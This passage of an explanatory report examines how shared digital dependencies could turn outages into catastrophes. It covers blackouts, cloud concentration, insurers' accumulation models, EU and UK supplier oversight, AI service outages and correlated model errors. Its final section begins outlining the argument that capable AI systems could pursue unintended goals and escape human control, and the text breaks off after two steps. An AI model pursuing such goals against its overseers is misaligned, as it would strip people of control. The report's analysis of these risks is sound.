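The researchers did not test any of these measures in the simulation. But because the shortage depends heavily on how long the power is off, the results suggest that spare parts and local grids, which give engineers somewhere to start restoring power, should help more than finding a few extra software flaws. Spare transformers would also shorten a blackout caused by a solar storm, which finding software flaws cannot prevent. Weak market incentives are again the obstacle.

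### Losing the internet while the power stays on

Most of the deaths that researchers fear in a long outage would come from losing electricity. Losing the internet does much less damage to the things that keep people alive:

| Need | The internet fails but the power stays on | The power fails |
|---|---|---|
| Water | Pumps run, though staff may have to operate them on site | Pumps stop when their backup power runs out |
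| Food | Fridges and mills work, but ordering and card payments may fail | Refrigeration, processing and fuel pumps fail too |
| Hospitals | Equipment works, but shared records may be out of reach | Equipment depends on generators and fuel deliveries |
| Money | People can pay in cash while it lasts | Cash machines and most tills stop as well |

Tonga's five weeks without its international cable are the clearest natural example of a very long outage. Repairing the domestic cable between its islands took another 18 months. Businesses and families suffered, but ships and aircraft could still bring supplies, and the lost connection did not cause mass deaths. However, Tonga is small, and much of its food comes from local farms and the sea.

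Governments have also cut off much larger populations from the internet on purpose. Iran's did so for about a week in November 2019, during protests over fuel prices. Many domestic services kept running on a national network, and the government could restore the rest whenever it chose, so the shutdown was only a mild test of what a real failure would do. Security forces killed hundreds of protesters in the same period, which would have made a smaller number of deaths from the shutdown hard to notice. The Indian government cut internet access for about seven million people in the Kashmir valley in August 2019 and began to restore a slow, restricted service only in January 2020. Businesses lost a lot of money and patients had trouble reaching doctors, but there was no general collapse of the food or water supply.

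These cases might understate the risk to food supplies in a highly automated country. Durham University's *Replacing humans with machines is leaving truckloads of food stranded and unusable* (2026) argues that if a digital system cannot confirm a shipment, nobody can release, insure or legally sell it, even if the food is good. A long loss of data could therefore leave food rotting in warehouses that still have power. Governments can lift the legal part of this barrier in an emergency, as port authorities did when they let Maersk file its customs papers later. Working out by hand which shop needs which food would be harder than suspending the rules.

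### Puerto Rico's months without electricity

Hurricane Maria cut off power to all of Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017, and the last customers waited about eleven months to get it back. The official death toll stood at 64 for most of the following year. Researchers at George Washington University then estimated that 2,975 more people had died by February 2018 than would have been expected without the hurricane. A Harvard-led survey of 3,299 households had earlier estimated 4,645 extra deaths between the hurricane and the end of 2017, though with a wide range, from 793 to 8,498. The average household in the survey had gone 84 days without electricity, and relatives blamed about a third of the deaths on delayed or interrupted medical care.

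These estimated deaths amount to 0.09 to 0.14 per cent of Puerto Rico's population, then about 3.3 million. The same death rate worldwide would kill roughly 7 to 12 million people. That is close to the 10 million deaths that Bostrom and Cirkovic would count as a global catastrophe, but Arnscheidt and colleagues' benchmark of 10 per cent of humanity is roughly 70 to 110 times higher.

This comparison is very rough. The hurricane also wrecked homes, roads and water systems, so the blackout did not cause all the deaths, and hundreds of millions of people elsewhere already live without electricity. On the other hand, Puerto Rico imports most of its food, and ships kept bringing it. Fuel, generators and repair crews came from the American mainland, and more than 100,000 people left the island. Puerto Rico is therefore good evidence that a long blackout kills sick and elderly people even when help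 arrives, but we can learn little from it about the famine that Blouin and colleagues fear.

### Working by hand, without help from outside

ITU is probably right that many organisations could not go back to paper overnight. In its solar storm scenario, hospital staff who have only ever used electronic records cannot find patients' information, and bank branches have too little cash to serve their customers. Some of this would improve with practice, since a nurse can learn within days to keep paper notes. But practice cannot recover a list of allergies from a failed server, so hospitals need to print or separately store the most important records beforehand. Preparation can also preserve skills, and ITU mentions that pilots now take special training to fly without satellite navigation.

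People would also find new ways to meet basic needs. Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger and colleagues (2016), in *Non food needs if industry is disabled*, considered a worldwide electrical failure that stopped much of modern industry. They concluded that nearly everyone could still have water, sanitation, shelter, basic health care and transport in the short and medium term, and that feeding people would be the hardest problem. Jehn and colleagues point out that paper mills and breweries could switch to making food. But converting a factory takes power and organisation, and their review treats effective government as the factor all the others depend on.

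Outside help has mattered in almost every recovery so far. Maersk got help from Deloitte and IBM, Spain from France and Morocco, Tonga from a foreign repair ship, and Puerto Rico from the mainland. A global failure would remove that help. Suppose each of ten equal regions could repair its own grid in 100 days, and could lend a tenth of its crews if its own power was on. If one region fails, the other nine nearly double its workforce and it recovers in about 53 days. If five fail, the other five can add only 10 per cent to each workforce, and repairs take about 91 days. If all ten fail, no region can lend crews and repairs take 100 days.

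In this example, losing all outside help roughly doubles the repair time. A shortage of parts is a bigger problem than a shortage of crews, because a region that makes no large transformers cannot replace them until a factory elsewhere has power and ships are running. Food supplies also depend on trade. Jehn and colleagues found that no place was resilient to every global catastrophe, and that even Australia, which was resilient to the widest range, would need continued trade.

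At first, the main difficulty would be getting existing food to people. If the power stays off for several months, through a growing season, farms may also produce less, because modern harvests depend on fertiliser, pesticides and machinery, as Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*. Sharing food fairly can solve the distribution problem, but it can only reduce the harm from smaller harvests.

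### Could a digital fault cause a year without power?

The danger is greatest when a large part of the world loses electricity for about a year, but it is hard to see how a software fault alone could cause that. If a bad update or a worm shuts down a grid but leaves its generators and transformers intact, engineers can reinstall the software and restart the grid. Maersk reinstalled 45,000 PCs in ten days, although it had working suppliers to help. Even in Herwix's simulation of a cyberattack that disables 90 per cent of the American grid, power returns within weeks in the more favourable runs.

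An attacker who could make control systems destroy the equipment they run might cause a much longer outage. Johansmeyer (2025), who examined whether a cyberattack on the grid would lead to civil unrest, doubts that this threat deserves so much attention. A great deal has to go wrong for such an attack to succeed even partially, and defences have largely held so far, though they must keep adapting. That record is reassuring about the kinds of attack already tried, but less so about a coordinated attack on many countries' control systems, which nobody has yet carried out.

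Shared digital systems could more plausibly make a blackout with another cause last longer or do more harm. ITU warns that one event can use up the spare capacity that people would need to survive the next. After a solar storm, engineers might have enough transformers but no working network for coordinating repairs, and shops might have food but no way to order more. Herwix's figures give a rough idea of the extra harm. After the nuclear pulse, America would lose 106 days' food per person at today's level of digitalisation, and another 27 days' if it were more digitalised.

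## How insurers and regulators measure reliance on a few suppliers

Insurers and financial regulators try to measure shared dependencies. Insurers need to decide how much money to hold in case thousands of customers claim at once, though nobody has lived through a year-long digital outage. Regulators use the measurements to decide which suppliers to watch.

### When thousands of claims arrive together

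Insurance normally works because only a few customers have a claim in any year, and everyone else's premiums pay for them. Suppose an insurer covers 5,000 small companies, each with a 2 per cent chance of a claim each year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about 100, with a standard deviation of about 10, so enough money for 140 claims will cover almost any year. But if 2,000 of the companies use the same cloud provider and it fails for several days, 2,000 claims, twenty years' worth, arrive at once. Insurers call this accumulation. Signing up more customers makes ordinary claims more predictable, but those 2,000 companies would still all claim together if their provider failed.

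The EU's insurance regulator lists a cloud outage among the scenarios that insurers should test. Lopez and Nkameni (2026), in *Cloud failure and cyber insurance*, propose a way to do it. They divide an interruption into three periods. The cloud service is down for T days, the customer gets a partial backup running after U days, and full recovery takes another V days once the service returns. If the backup starts in time, the insured loss is

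a × [U + b(T − U) + bV/2]

where a is the cost of one day's interruption and b is the share of that cost that remains with the backup running. Without a backup, the loss is a × (T + V/2). For a company that loses €2,700 a day, a five-day outage followed by a two-day recovery costs €16,200. A backup that starts after two days and prevents 60 per cent of the loss reduces this to €9,720.

Data on large cloud failures are scarce, so Lopez and Nkameni took many of their values from a 2018 report by Lloyd's of London. In the main version of their model, the outage lasts two days on average, about twice as long as Microsoft's in November 2026. In a harsher version, it lasts five days. They assume that one customer in five has no usable backup and that the others need 2.1 days on average to start theirs. Once running, a backup prevents 50 to 70 per cent of the loss.

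In the simulated data, customers whose backups started in time lost about €5,300 on average, and the rest lost about €6,200. This comparison understates how much backups help, because short outages end before a backup can start. The outages in the first group therefore lasted twice as long as those in the second.

Lopez and Nkameni then asked how an insurer with 5,000 small and medium-sized customers should spread its exposure across five cloud providers. Their method chooses the exposures w that minimise

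½w′Σw + λm′w

The first term measures how much losses vary in ordinary years, when customers have separate interruptions. The second adds up what the insurer would lose if each provider in turn failed for all its customers. The insurer chooses λ, the weight it gives to such disasters, and sets a profit target.

The best mix was uneven, and in most versions the largest share went to the provider that failed most often, because the model assumes that customers with higher expected losses pay higher premiums. With a high enough profit target, the best mix could exclude the provider that failed least often. An insurer that looks only at ordinary years may therefore concentrate its customers on one unreliable provider and lose heavily if that provider fails completely.

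The second term is a weak guard against concentration because it adds up the losses from all five possible provider failures. Suppose a failure costs the insurer €6,000 per affected customer, whichever provider fails. If all 5,000 customers use one provider, its failure costs €30 million. If they are spread evenly across the five, no single failure costs more than €6 million, but the term still comes to €30 million. The term gives the insurer a reason to avoid providers whose failures cost more per customer, but only the first term rewards spreading customers across providers. A measure based on the worst single failure would reflect the danger of concentration better.

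Lopez and Nkameni describe their numbers as assumptions for a stress test, not estimates of how real providers behave. They also advise insurers to monitor total exposure to each provider rather than reject individual customers because of the cloud they use. To do this, insurers need to know which cloud each customer depends on, and customers may not know this themselves.

### A $3.5 trillion attack on payments

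Lloyd's has also published a much larger scenario, which it produced with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies. In it, a cyberattack disrupts a major payment system and the world economy loses $3.5 trillion over five years (Lloyd's (2023)). That figure is an average of three versions, weighted by their probabilities:

| Version | Loss over five years | Assumed probability |
|---|---|---|
| Major | $2.2 trillion | 3.32% |
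| Severe | About $9 trillion, inferred from the average | 0.50% |
| Extreme | $16 trillion | 0.12% |

Lloyd's describes these probabilities as the chance of an attack within five years, but this is inconsistent with its description of the mildest version as a "1 in 30-year" event. A 3.32 per cent chance in five years means about one attack every 150 years, while one attack every 30 years would require that chance each year. The extreme version has about a 2 per cent chance of happening within a century if its probability covers five years, and about 11 per cent if it covers one year.

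Only the extreme version of the payment attack would cost more than $10 trillion, the loss that Bostrom and Cirkovic would count as a global catastrophe. The average loss is about a third of that, in the range where they deliberately left the definition vague. A pandemic scenario in the same series costs $13.6 trillion on average, and Lloyd's (2024) equates its mildest version, at $7.3 trillion, with 1.1 per cent of world output. By the same ratio, the average payment attack would cost about 0.5 per cent of world output and the extreme one about 2.4 per cent.

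The scenario supports the claim that a digital failure could be an economic disaster, but it is not an example of the fifth step. It measures lost output rather than deaths, and in *Counting the economic cost* Lloyd's expects a full recovery by the third year. Lloyd's also gives a reason to doubt that such an attack would succeed. The attackers would have to be extremely sophisticated, because most payment companies run their own software and may have few dependencies in common.

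Insurers could not pay for a $3.5 trillion loss. It is nearly 400 times what companies worldwide spent on cyber insurance in 2022, which Lloyd's puts at just over $9 billion.

### What policies leave out

Insurers protect themselves from accumulation partly through policy wording. Most policies set a maximum payment, and many cover an interruption only after a waiting period. Brokers typically cite waiting periods of 8 or 12 hours (Hinton, 2026, *Microsoft's Email Outage Outlasted Common Waiting Periods*). The Microsoft outage lasted almost 24 hours, longer than either period, while Cloudflare's failure in November 2025 lasted less than 8 hours.

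Some policies cover attacks but not accidents, which would rule out claims for a software defect like Microsoft's (Recamara, 2026, *Microsoft 365 outage loss estimates range from minimal to $700 million*). Customers also have to prove that they lost income, which is hard if an order came a day late rather than not at all.

Policies also commonly exclude war and the failure of public infrastructure, such as the power grid. Merck's insurers refused to pay for its NotPetya losses, arguing that the attack was an act of war, but courts in New Jersey sided with Merck. Lloyd's has since required its insurers to exclude the most damaging attacks by states. These exclusions remove many of the events that could lead to a catastrophe, so insurers' figures for their own losses mostly cover milder events.

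Estimates of insured losses differ widely even after an outage has happened. Within days of the Microsoft failure, they ranged from $100 million to $700 million (Howard, 2026, *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M*). The risk-modelling company CyberCube thought the loss would most likely be below $100 million (Actuarial Post, *Less than $100m estimated losses from Microsoft outage*).

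The frequency of events that have never happened is much harder to estimate. Suppose the world has gone 25 years without a crippling attack on payments. If such attacks happen once in 30 years on average, the chance of going 25 years without one is 43 per cent. If they happen once in 1,000 years, the chance is 98 per cent. The record is slight evidence for the lower rate but cannot rule out the higher one, so any estimate depends mostly on expert judgement.

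### How the EU picks suppliers to supervise

Regulators can do something insurers cannot, which is to require companies to reveal their suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, has applied since January 2025 to financial companies, including banks, insurers and crypto firms. Three European authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, use it to decide which technology suppliers are critical. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) sets out the procedure:

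1. Financial companies keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers, and the authorities collect them.
2. Together with national regulators, the authorities assess each supplier's importance to the financial system, whether companies use it for critical functions and how easily they could replace it.
3. The authorities notify suppliers they consider critical, listen to any objections and make a final decision.

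The authorities named the first 19 critical suppliers on 18 November 2025. The list includes AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, along with data-centre operators, telecoms companies and specialist financial technology firms (TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*). It does not include CrowdStrike or Cloudflare, whose network failed the day the suppliers were named. The registers also miss free software such as Log4j, because a bank that uses it has no contract with its volunteer maintainers to record.

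Each critical supplier has a lead overseer from one of the three authorities. Under DORA, the overseer can demand documents, inspect the supplier's premises and recommend changes to its security or its use of subcontractors. A supplier that refuses to cooperate with an investigation faces daily fines of up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. The recommendations are not binding, but the authorities can publicise a refusal to follow them. As a last resort, national regulators can order banks to stop using the supplier.

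That threat is weakest against the largest suppliers, because banks could not quickly leave a supplier like AWS without causing the disruption that regulators want to prevent. Some risk managers also doubt how much control EU regulators will have over American cloud companies, even though the list includes some of their European subsidiaries (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026, *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*).

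DORA also requires financial companies to report serious technical incidents. The first annual report attributed about a third of failures to outside suppliers (Walker, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*, 2026). The European Central Bank found that about one in five cyber incidents at euro-area banks began with a supplier (EconoTimes, *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks*, 2026). The two figures cover different companies and kinds of incident, so they don't contradict each other.

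Neither figure measures correlated failure. If 300 banks each have a fault of their own on different days, and one supplier's outage later stops 100 banks together, suppliers account for a quarter of the 400 failures. They would also account for a quarter if 100 small suppliers had each stopped one bank on different days. A more useful statistic would be the largest number of banks that lost the same service at the same time.

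### The British regime for critical third parties

Britain's rules for "critical third parties" also took effect in January 2025, but they apply to a supplier only after the Treasury has designated it (Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*). The Treasury acts on recommendations from the financial regulators, and in 2024 it expected each decision to take about six months (HM Treasury (2024)). In July 2026 it designated the first four suppliers, which are the British or European cloud subsidiaries of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle (UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*). There is no limit on the number of suppliers, and the government expects to add more.

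| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates suppliers | Three European financial authorities | The Treasury |
| First designations | 19, in November 2025 | 4, in July 2026 |
| Main powers | Inspections, recommendations, and fines for refusing to cooperate | Information requests, assessments and binding rules |
| Sector protected | Finance | Finance |

British regulators can make and enforce rules for the suppliers themselves, a more direct power than the EU's non-binding recommendations. Designated suppliers must follow six fundamental rules, similar in style to the principles for banks (Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations 'bring UK critical third parties regime to life'*).

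Britain also has a useful way of measuring a bank's own resilience. Financial companies must set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, meaning the most disruption that would be acceptable (Shelby, 2026, *The AI Resilience Gap*). A bank might decide, for example, that customers can go without payments for at most 12 hours. It must then show that it could stay within that limit in severe but plausible scenarios. This measures what customers would experience, which a supplier's market share does not. But banks that each pass the test may still fail at the same time, for instance if they all plan to rent the same spare servers.

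Both regimes protect only finance, which is their main gap. In Britain, oversight of a supplier explicitly covers only its important services to the financial sector. Hospitals may benefit if Amazon strengthens equipment that they share with banks, but nobody supervises Amazon on the hospitals' behalf under these rules. Other laws, such as the EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, impose duties on hospitals, energy companies and cloud providers, but they deal mainly with each organisation's own security rather than with how many others rely on it.

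It is too early to judge whether supervision works. When Microsoft's email failed in November 2026, the company had been under the EU's regime for only a year and Britain's for four months. Seyfferth (2026), in *EU-Aufseher erwarten direkte Finanzaufsicht für KI-Firmen*, reports that European supervisors expect to oversee AI companies directly, as well as cloud providers.

### Could more competition help?

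Supervision is meant to make the few dominant companies more reliable, whereas the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American civil liberties group, wants to reduce their dominance. Writing for the EFF after the November outages, Mir (2026) argued in *Outage Chaos* that the internet relies too much on "a few cloud monopolists". The proposed remedies are enforcing antitrust law, which restrains monopolies, and requiring different companies' services to work together (interoperability), which would make it easier for a customer to switch clouds or use two at once.

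Groups that often disagree about regulation support the idea. The consumer group Public Citizen made a similar call after Cloudflare's 2025 failure (Common Dreams' *Cloudflare Outage Ruin Your Morning?*). In *When Systems Go Down, Competition Matters*, Anthony (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute urges policymakers to treat competition as a form of infrastructure.

Estimates of concentration in the cloud market depend on the measure used. USC's *Too Big To Fail* (2025) puts AWS's share of the global market at about 30 per cent. Synergy Research Group, a market-research firm, put Microsoft's at about 20 per cent and Google's at about 13 per cent in late 2025, for a combined share of roughly 63 per cent. Lopez and Nkameni, however, cite a share of more than 95 per cent for five companies in 2022. Most of the difference is probably because their figure comes from a survey of organisations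 that use the cloud, whereas Synergy counts worldwide revenue.

Market share is a poor guide to risk. CrowdStrike had less than a fifth of its market when its update stopped 8.5 million computers, while a provider with a large share may spread its customers over many regions that rarely fail together.

Breaking up a provider would help only if the new companies stopped sharing weaknesses. If a court divided AWS into three companies that kept the same software, a defect like the one in DynamoDB's address automation would still exist in all three. Separating Amazon's cloud business from its retail business would leave just as many cloud customers dependent on one supplier.

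Smaller providers might also be less reliable. Suppose a provider serving 30 per cent of a country's companies is split into three, each serving 10 per cent but failing 50 per cent more often. The average number of companies out of action would rise by half, although the worst single failure would be a third as large. The split would increase the harm if harm is proportional to the number of companies that fail together, but halve it if harm grows with the square of that number (3 × 1.5 × 10² = 450, compared with 30² = 900). The proportional assumption may be close to the truth for shops, while the square seems more realistic for hospitals.

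Companies that object to intervention cite large providers' achievements. In 2023 Microsoft told the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, to avoid any step that might disturb the competition behind the cloud's "explosive innovation and growth" (Jacobin). Microsoft has an obvious interest in that conclusion. A more neutral objection is that data centres take so much capital to build that some concentration is very likely whatever regulators do (The Nation (2025)).

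Interoperability avoids the cost of breaking up large providers, and the EU's Data Act already requires cloud providers to make switching easier. Interoperability would help most when customers plan their moves in advance. If a provider with 30 per cent of the market failed completely, the others would need 43 per cent more capacity to take all its customers, and a sudden rush could overload them. Software that lets programs run on any cloud would also become a shared dependency.

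Supervision, by contrast, may help the largest suppliers grow. A bank that has to justify its choice of supplier to a regulator will feel safer with one that the regulator already inspects. T-Systems, which is owned by Deutsche Telekom, one of the EU's 19 critical suppliers, has presented DORA as strengthening its position with financial companies (Qué!'s *T-Systems refuerza su posicionamiento como proveedor tecnológico para el sector financiero* (2026)). This marketing suggests how suppliers hope to use the rules, but it isn't evidence that the market has shifted. Large suppliers can also handle the paperwork more easily. If meeting banks' requirements costs €5 million a year, that is 5 per cent of revenue for a supplier with sales of €100 million and 0.005 per cent for one with sales of €100 billion.

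Supervision aims to make a large provider fail less often, and competition aims to reduce the number of customers who fail with it, so the two can work together. Lopez and Nkameni cite research by the EU's securities regulator which found that outsourcing to cloud providers makes the whole financial system safer only if the providers are significantly more reliable than the companies they serve. With better records of failures, regulators could check whether providers meet this condition. Regulators could also extend supplier registers to hospitals and other essential services. This would show where the largest groups of services depend on the same supplier, and it would cost far less than breaking up a cloud company.

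## AI models as a new shared dependency

Many businesses now use AI models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT to write software, answer customers and, as agents, carry out long tasks with little supervision. But the EU's and Britain's first lists of critical suppliers included neither company. Customers' programs usually send each request over the internet to computers run by the developer and wait for a reply. A fault in one model can therefore affect thousands of businesses at once, either because the model stops responding or because it gives them all the same wrong answer. Both kinds of failure can happen without an AI system pursuing harmful goals of its own.

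### When the model stops answering

*The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) includes Claude's many problems in August. On 5 August, four of Anthropic's newest models began returning errors at about 3 a.m. New York time (McNeal, 2026, *Is Claude down for you?*). The incident lasted 7 hours and 8 minutes, according to Pulsetic's *Degraded performance of multiple models* (2026). Anthropic's customer status log (2026) lists incidents on ten of the fifteen days from 12 to 26 August. The longest lasted just over four hours, and another on 24 August lasted 2 hours and 46 minutes (Anthropic, 2026, *Elevated errors for multiple models*).

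Anthropic told customers that it had identified the cause of several of these outages, but didn't disclose it. Heavy demand is a plausible contributor. Carrier Management (2026) reported that Anthropic had cited "unprecedented demand" during an outage in March, and Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026) described a shortage of computing power in April.

On 23 July some users of ChatGPT, the programming tool Codex and OpenAI's API (the connection through which customers' own programs use its models) had trouble for 6 hours and 42 minutes. OpenAI (2026) traced this to an infrastructure provider, whose maintenance system extended routine work to more network equipment than intended and removed the routes that carried traffic into and out of one region. After service first recovered, the provider's automatic defence against floods of malicious traffic began discarding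 genuine traffic, which prolonged the disruption. Amazon's health checks had also prolonged its outage in October 2025.

Two days later, a configuration update stopped an internal OpenAI service that handled logins and other functions. Engineers reversed the update after 51 minutes, but a bug let an automated system install it again, which caused another 34 minutes of trouble (OpenAI (2026)). The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026) counted this as the company's fourth incident in four days. ChatGPT, Codex and the APIs, which OpenAI had merged into a single platform in May to concentrate its engineers' efforts, all failed together.

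Public accounts describe what customers could not do but give little idea of the cost. Programmers were probably the worst affected. Outlook Business' *Claude users reported problems across Chat, Code, the app and API* states that 41 per cent of the complaints on 24 August concerned Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Businesses that had built Claude into their own products would have received errors instead of replies. The Next Web points out that an agent cut off mid-task also disrupts the work it was managing. If it has cancelled one hotel booking but not yet made the next, somebody has to find out how far it got.

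Anthropic's figures show that its API worked for 99.46 per cent of the 90 days to 26 August, so it was down for about 12 hours. Amazon's Northern Virginia region lost 14 and a half hours in its large failure of 2025, but that was its total for the whole year. AI services are therefore less reliable than the cloud services they run on, though none of the AI outages lasted longer than a working day. These outages are good evidence for the first two of the five steps (reliance on one component, and a fault that stops many users at once) but very little evidence for the other three.

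### Three services down on one morning

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on 3 September 2026. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to fail at once. OpenAI blamed ChatGPT's outage on a routing error that lasted 34 minutes, and Anthropic blamed Claude's on an "infrastructure issue". SpaceXAI blamed Grok's on an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, which disrupted some of Grok's services for about three and a half hours. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), nobody has confirmed a common cause.

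Two of the three outages may well have had a common cause. SpaceXAI apologised to its "compute partners", and Anthropic is a large customer of its Colossus data centres in Memphis. Willison (2026) quotes a SpaceX filing, according to which Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing there until 2029. A business that kept Grok as its backup for Claude might not have known that both used the same site.

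The coincidence is hard to judge from timing alone. If each service had 20 independent two-hour outages a year, all three would be down together about once in 800 years. With 200 one-hour incidents each, this would happen about once in three years. OpenAI's status page listed roughly 166 incidents in nine months, so the higher rate is realistic for minor faults, but the failure in Memphis lasted several hours and was not minor.

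An outage can also spread from one AI service to another through their customers. When one model stops, some customers switch to another, and the extra demand may overload it. The AI companies also share ordinary suppliers. Haranas lists both OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations affected by Microsoft's November outage.

### The same mistake in many places

An AI model's wrong answers can go unnoticed for months, unlike an outage. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan did much to develop the idea that users of the same algorithm share its mistakes. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), they found that hiring can be worse overall when employers rank job applicants with the same algorithm, even if it never breaks down and is more accurate than any one employer's own judgement.

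In a small invented example, two firms each hire one of three applicants, one of whom is much better than the others, and a coin toss decides which firm chooses first. The algorithm ranks the best applicant first 60 per cent of the time, and each firm's own staff do so 50 per cent of the time. When either is wrong, the best applicant is equally likely to come second or third. If both firms rely on their own staff, who make independent mistakes, one of them hires the best applicant 81 per cent of the time. If both use the algorithm, this falls to 80 per cent, because when the algorithm is wrong, the second firm chooses from the same faulty ranking instead of assessing the applicants independently.

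Each firm still has a reason to use the algorithm. A firm that adopts it alone raises its chance of getting the best applicant from 41 to 47.5 per cent, while its rival's chance falls to 37.5 per cent. If the rival then adopts it too, its chance rises only to 40 per cent, and both firms end up slightly worse off than when they started.

Models from different developers also tend to make the same mistakes, so using several may not restore the fresh look. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models on two public sets of test results and a task of screening job applications. In one of the public sets, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree 33 per cent of the time. Errors were more alike between models with the same developer or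 the same underlying design, and among the more accurate models, which businesses are most likely to choose.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. How often this would happen by chance depends on the number of options per question, so the accuracy of a majority vote is easier to interpret. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. If the errors of 15 models were independent, their majority vote would be right on about 98 per cent of questions even if each model were right on only 75 per cent.

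Some of this agreement comes from faulty test questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 older models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that all of them got wrong. If the models had chosen at random among the nine wrong answers to each question, the most popular would have attracted about 23 per cent of them. On seven questions at least 36 models chose the same wrong answer, but six of those questions had an incorrect answer key or more than one right answer. Such questions were rare, so they cannot account for most shared errors. Some of the rest probably occurred because the questions were hard, just as Knight and Leveson's student programmers made the same mistakes on the hard parts of their task. Language models also learn from much of the same text, which makes shared errors more likely.

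### Three models take a vote

Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions, each is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and a company accepts the majority answer. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

Now suppose that 5 per cent of questions contain a trap that fools all three. Each model is still wrong 10 per cent of the time in total, so on the other 95 per cent of questions it errs independently with probability e = 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. The majority is then wrong with probability

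0.05 + 0.95 × [3e²(1 − e) + e³] ≈ 0.058

| Out of 1,000 questions | Independent errors | Half of each model's errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| One model is wrong | 100 | 100 |
| The majority is wrong | 28 | 58 |
| All three are wrong | 1 | 50 |

The vote still helps, but about half as much as the company expects. The last row matters more, because people tend to trust a unanimous answer, and here unanimous mistakes are 50 times as common as expected. Adding more models would not help with the 50 trap questions. Asking a second model to check the first also works less well, because when the first is wrong, the second would also be wrong 53 per cent of the time instead of 10 per cent.

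### Financial agents that share a model

A wrong answer does more damage if an agent acts on it before anyone reads it. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) examine what could happen if many financial agents ran on one model. Both work in the Federal Reserve System, though they present the paper as preliminary and the views as their own. They first define a single agent's expected harm as the probability that it does something harmful, multiplied by the harm's severity and reach, and then consider a population of agents.

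Their main result is that adding agents cannot reduce the worst losses below a floor set by the shared model. They measure these losses by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. Suppose each agent makes a costly error on one day in 100, independently of the others. On the worst 1 per cent of days, about 4 per cent of the agents err if there are 100 of them, and only 1.3 per cent if there are 10,000. Now suppose instead that the only errors come from a fault in the shared model that makes half of the agents err on one day in 100. Each agent errs half as often, but on the worst days half of them err, however many there are.

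Agents that act on one another's output can also pass errors along. Above a certain threshold, the errors spread through the population as a worm does. Separating the agents into groups can prevent the spread, but groups that use the same model still share its faults. Agents that defer to each other more under stress can fail together even without a shared fault.

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring cannot prevent irreversible harm, and that regulators should limit reliance on any single model in advance. The first conclusion depends on their assumption that no review can catch an irreversible action in time. That assumption sometimes fails for banks, because a bank that holds its agents' large payments for an hour can still cancel them. The numbers in their analysis are illustrative, and they leave estimating them from real data to others. Their work is a good reason to take the danger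 of shared models seriously, but it does not show how large that danger is.

### Competition, older versions and people

Several companies sell capable models, which makes this dependency easier to escape than many others. A customer that relied on one API with Anthropic's record would be without it for about 47 hours a year. Adding a second provider with the same record would reduce the time without either to 15 minutes a year, if the two failed independently. The events of 3 September cast some doubt on that assumption, so the customer should also ask where each provider rents its computers.

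Switching to another provider's model is fairly easy for simple requests, because models accept ordinary text. It is harder for an agent that a company has tested with one model and connected to its files and payment systems. The second provider also needs enough spare capacity to serve the new customers. If agents make switching harder, the case for supervising AI companies as critical suppliers will grow stronger. Supervisors would also have to identify the models that banks use through other suppliers' products, without their own contract with the AI company.

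Different versions of a model sometimes fail separately. On 17 August Claude Opus 5 recovered while Claude Sonnet 5 was still having trouble. But a login failure on 16 August affected Anthropic's website, API and programming tool, and the errors on 24 August affected both the new version of Opus and an older one. Claude for Government had no recorded downtime in the same 90 days, which suggests that a separately run copy can avoid the others' failures, although it may also carry much less traffic. Having several versions in use probably protects less against shared errors than against outages, because models from one developer tend to make similar mistakes. It does offer some protection against a mistake that is new in the latest version, as long as many customers have not yet upgraded.

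When an AI model fails, people can take over for a while if they still know how to do the work. Briefly's *Claude outages lay bare software developers' growing reliance on AI* describes programmers who turned to other tasks during another run of Claude outages. One of them thought that writing the code by hand might be slower than waiting. Switching tasks for an afternoon is sensible, but a bank that had replaced its payments staff with agents would have nobody to do the work. An error shared by every model requires more of people than an outage does, because someone has to know the subject well enough to doubt an answer on which all the models agree.

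## How the argument compares with the case for existential risk from AI

An AI model that stops answering or gives many customers the same wrong answer has failed to do what people wanted. The best-known argument that AI threatens human existence, by contrast, is about systems that work extremely well but pursue goals nobody intended. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces versions of this argument back to the novelist Samuel Butler, who imagined in 1863 that machines might come to dominate humanity.

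### How people could lose control for good

Linch (2026), in *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps*, gives a current and unusually plain version:

1. Large technology companies are building AI systems that will be better than people at almost every task of economic or military importance.
2. Many of these systems will pursue goals in the real world instead of just answering questions. Companies and armies want this, because an AI that can run a factory is worth more than one that only advises the manager.
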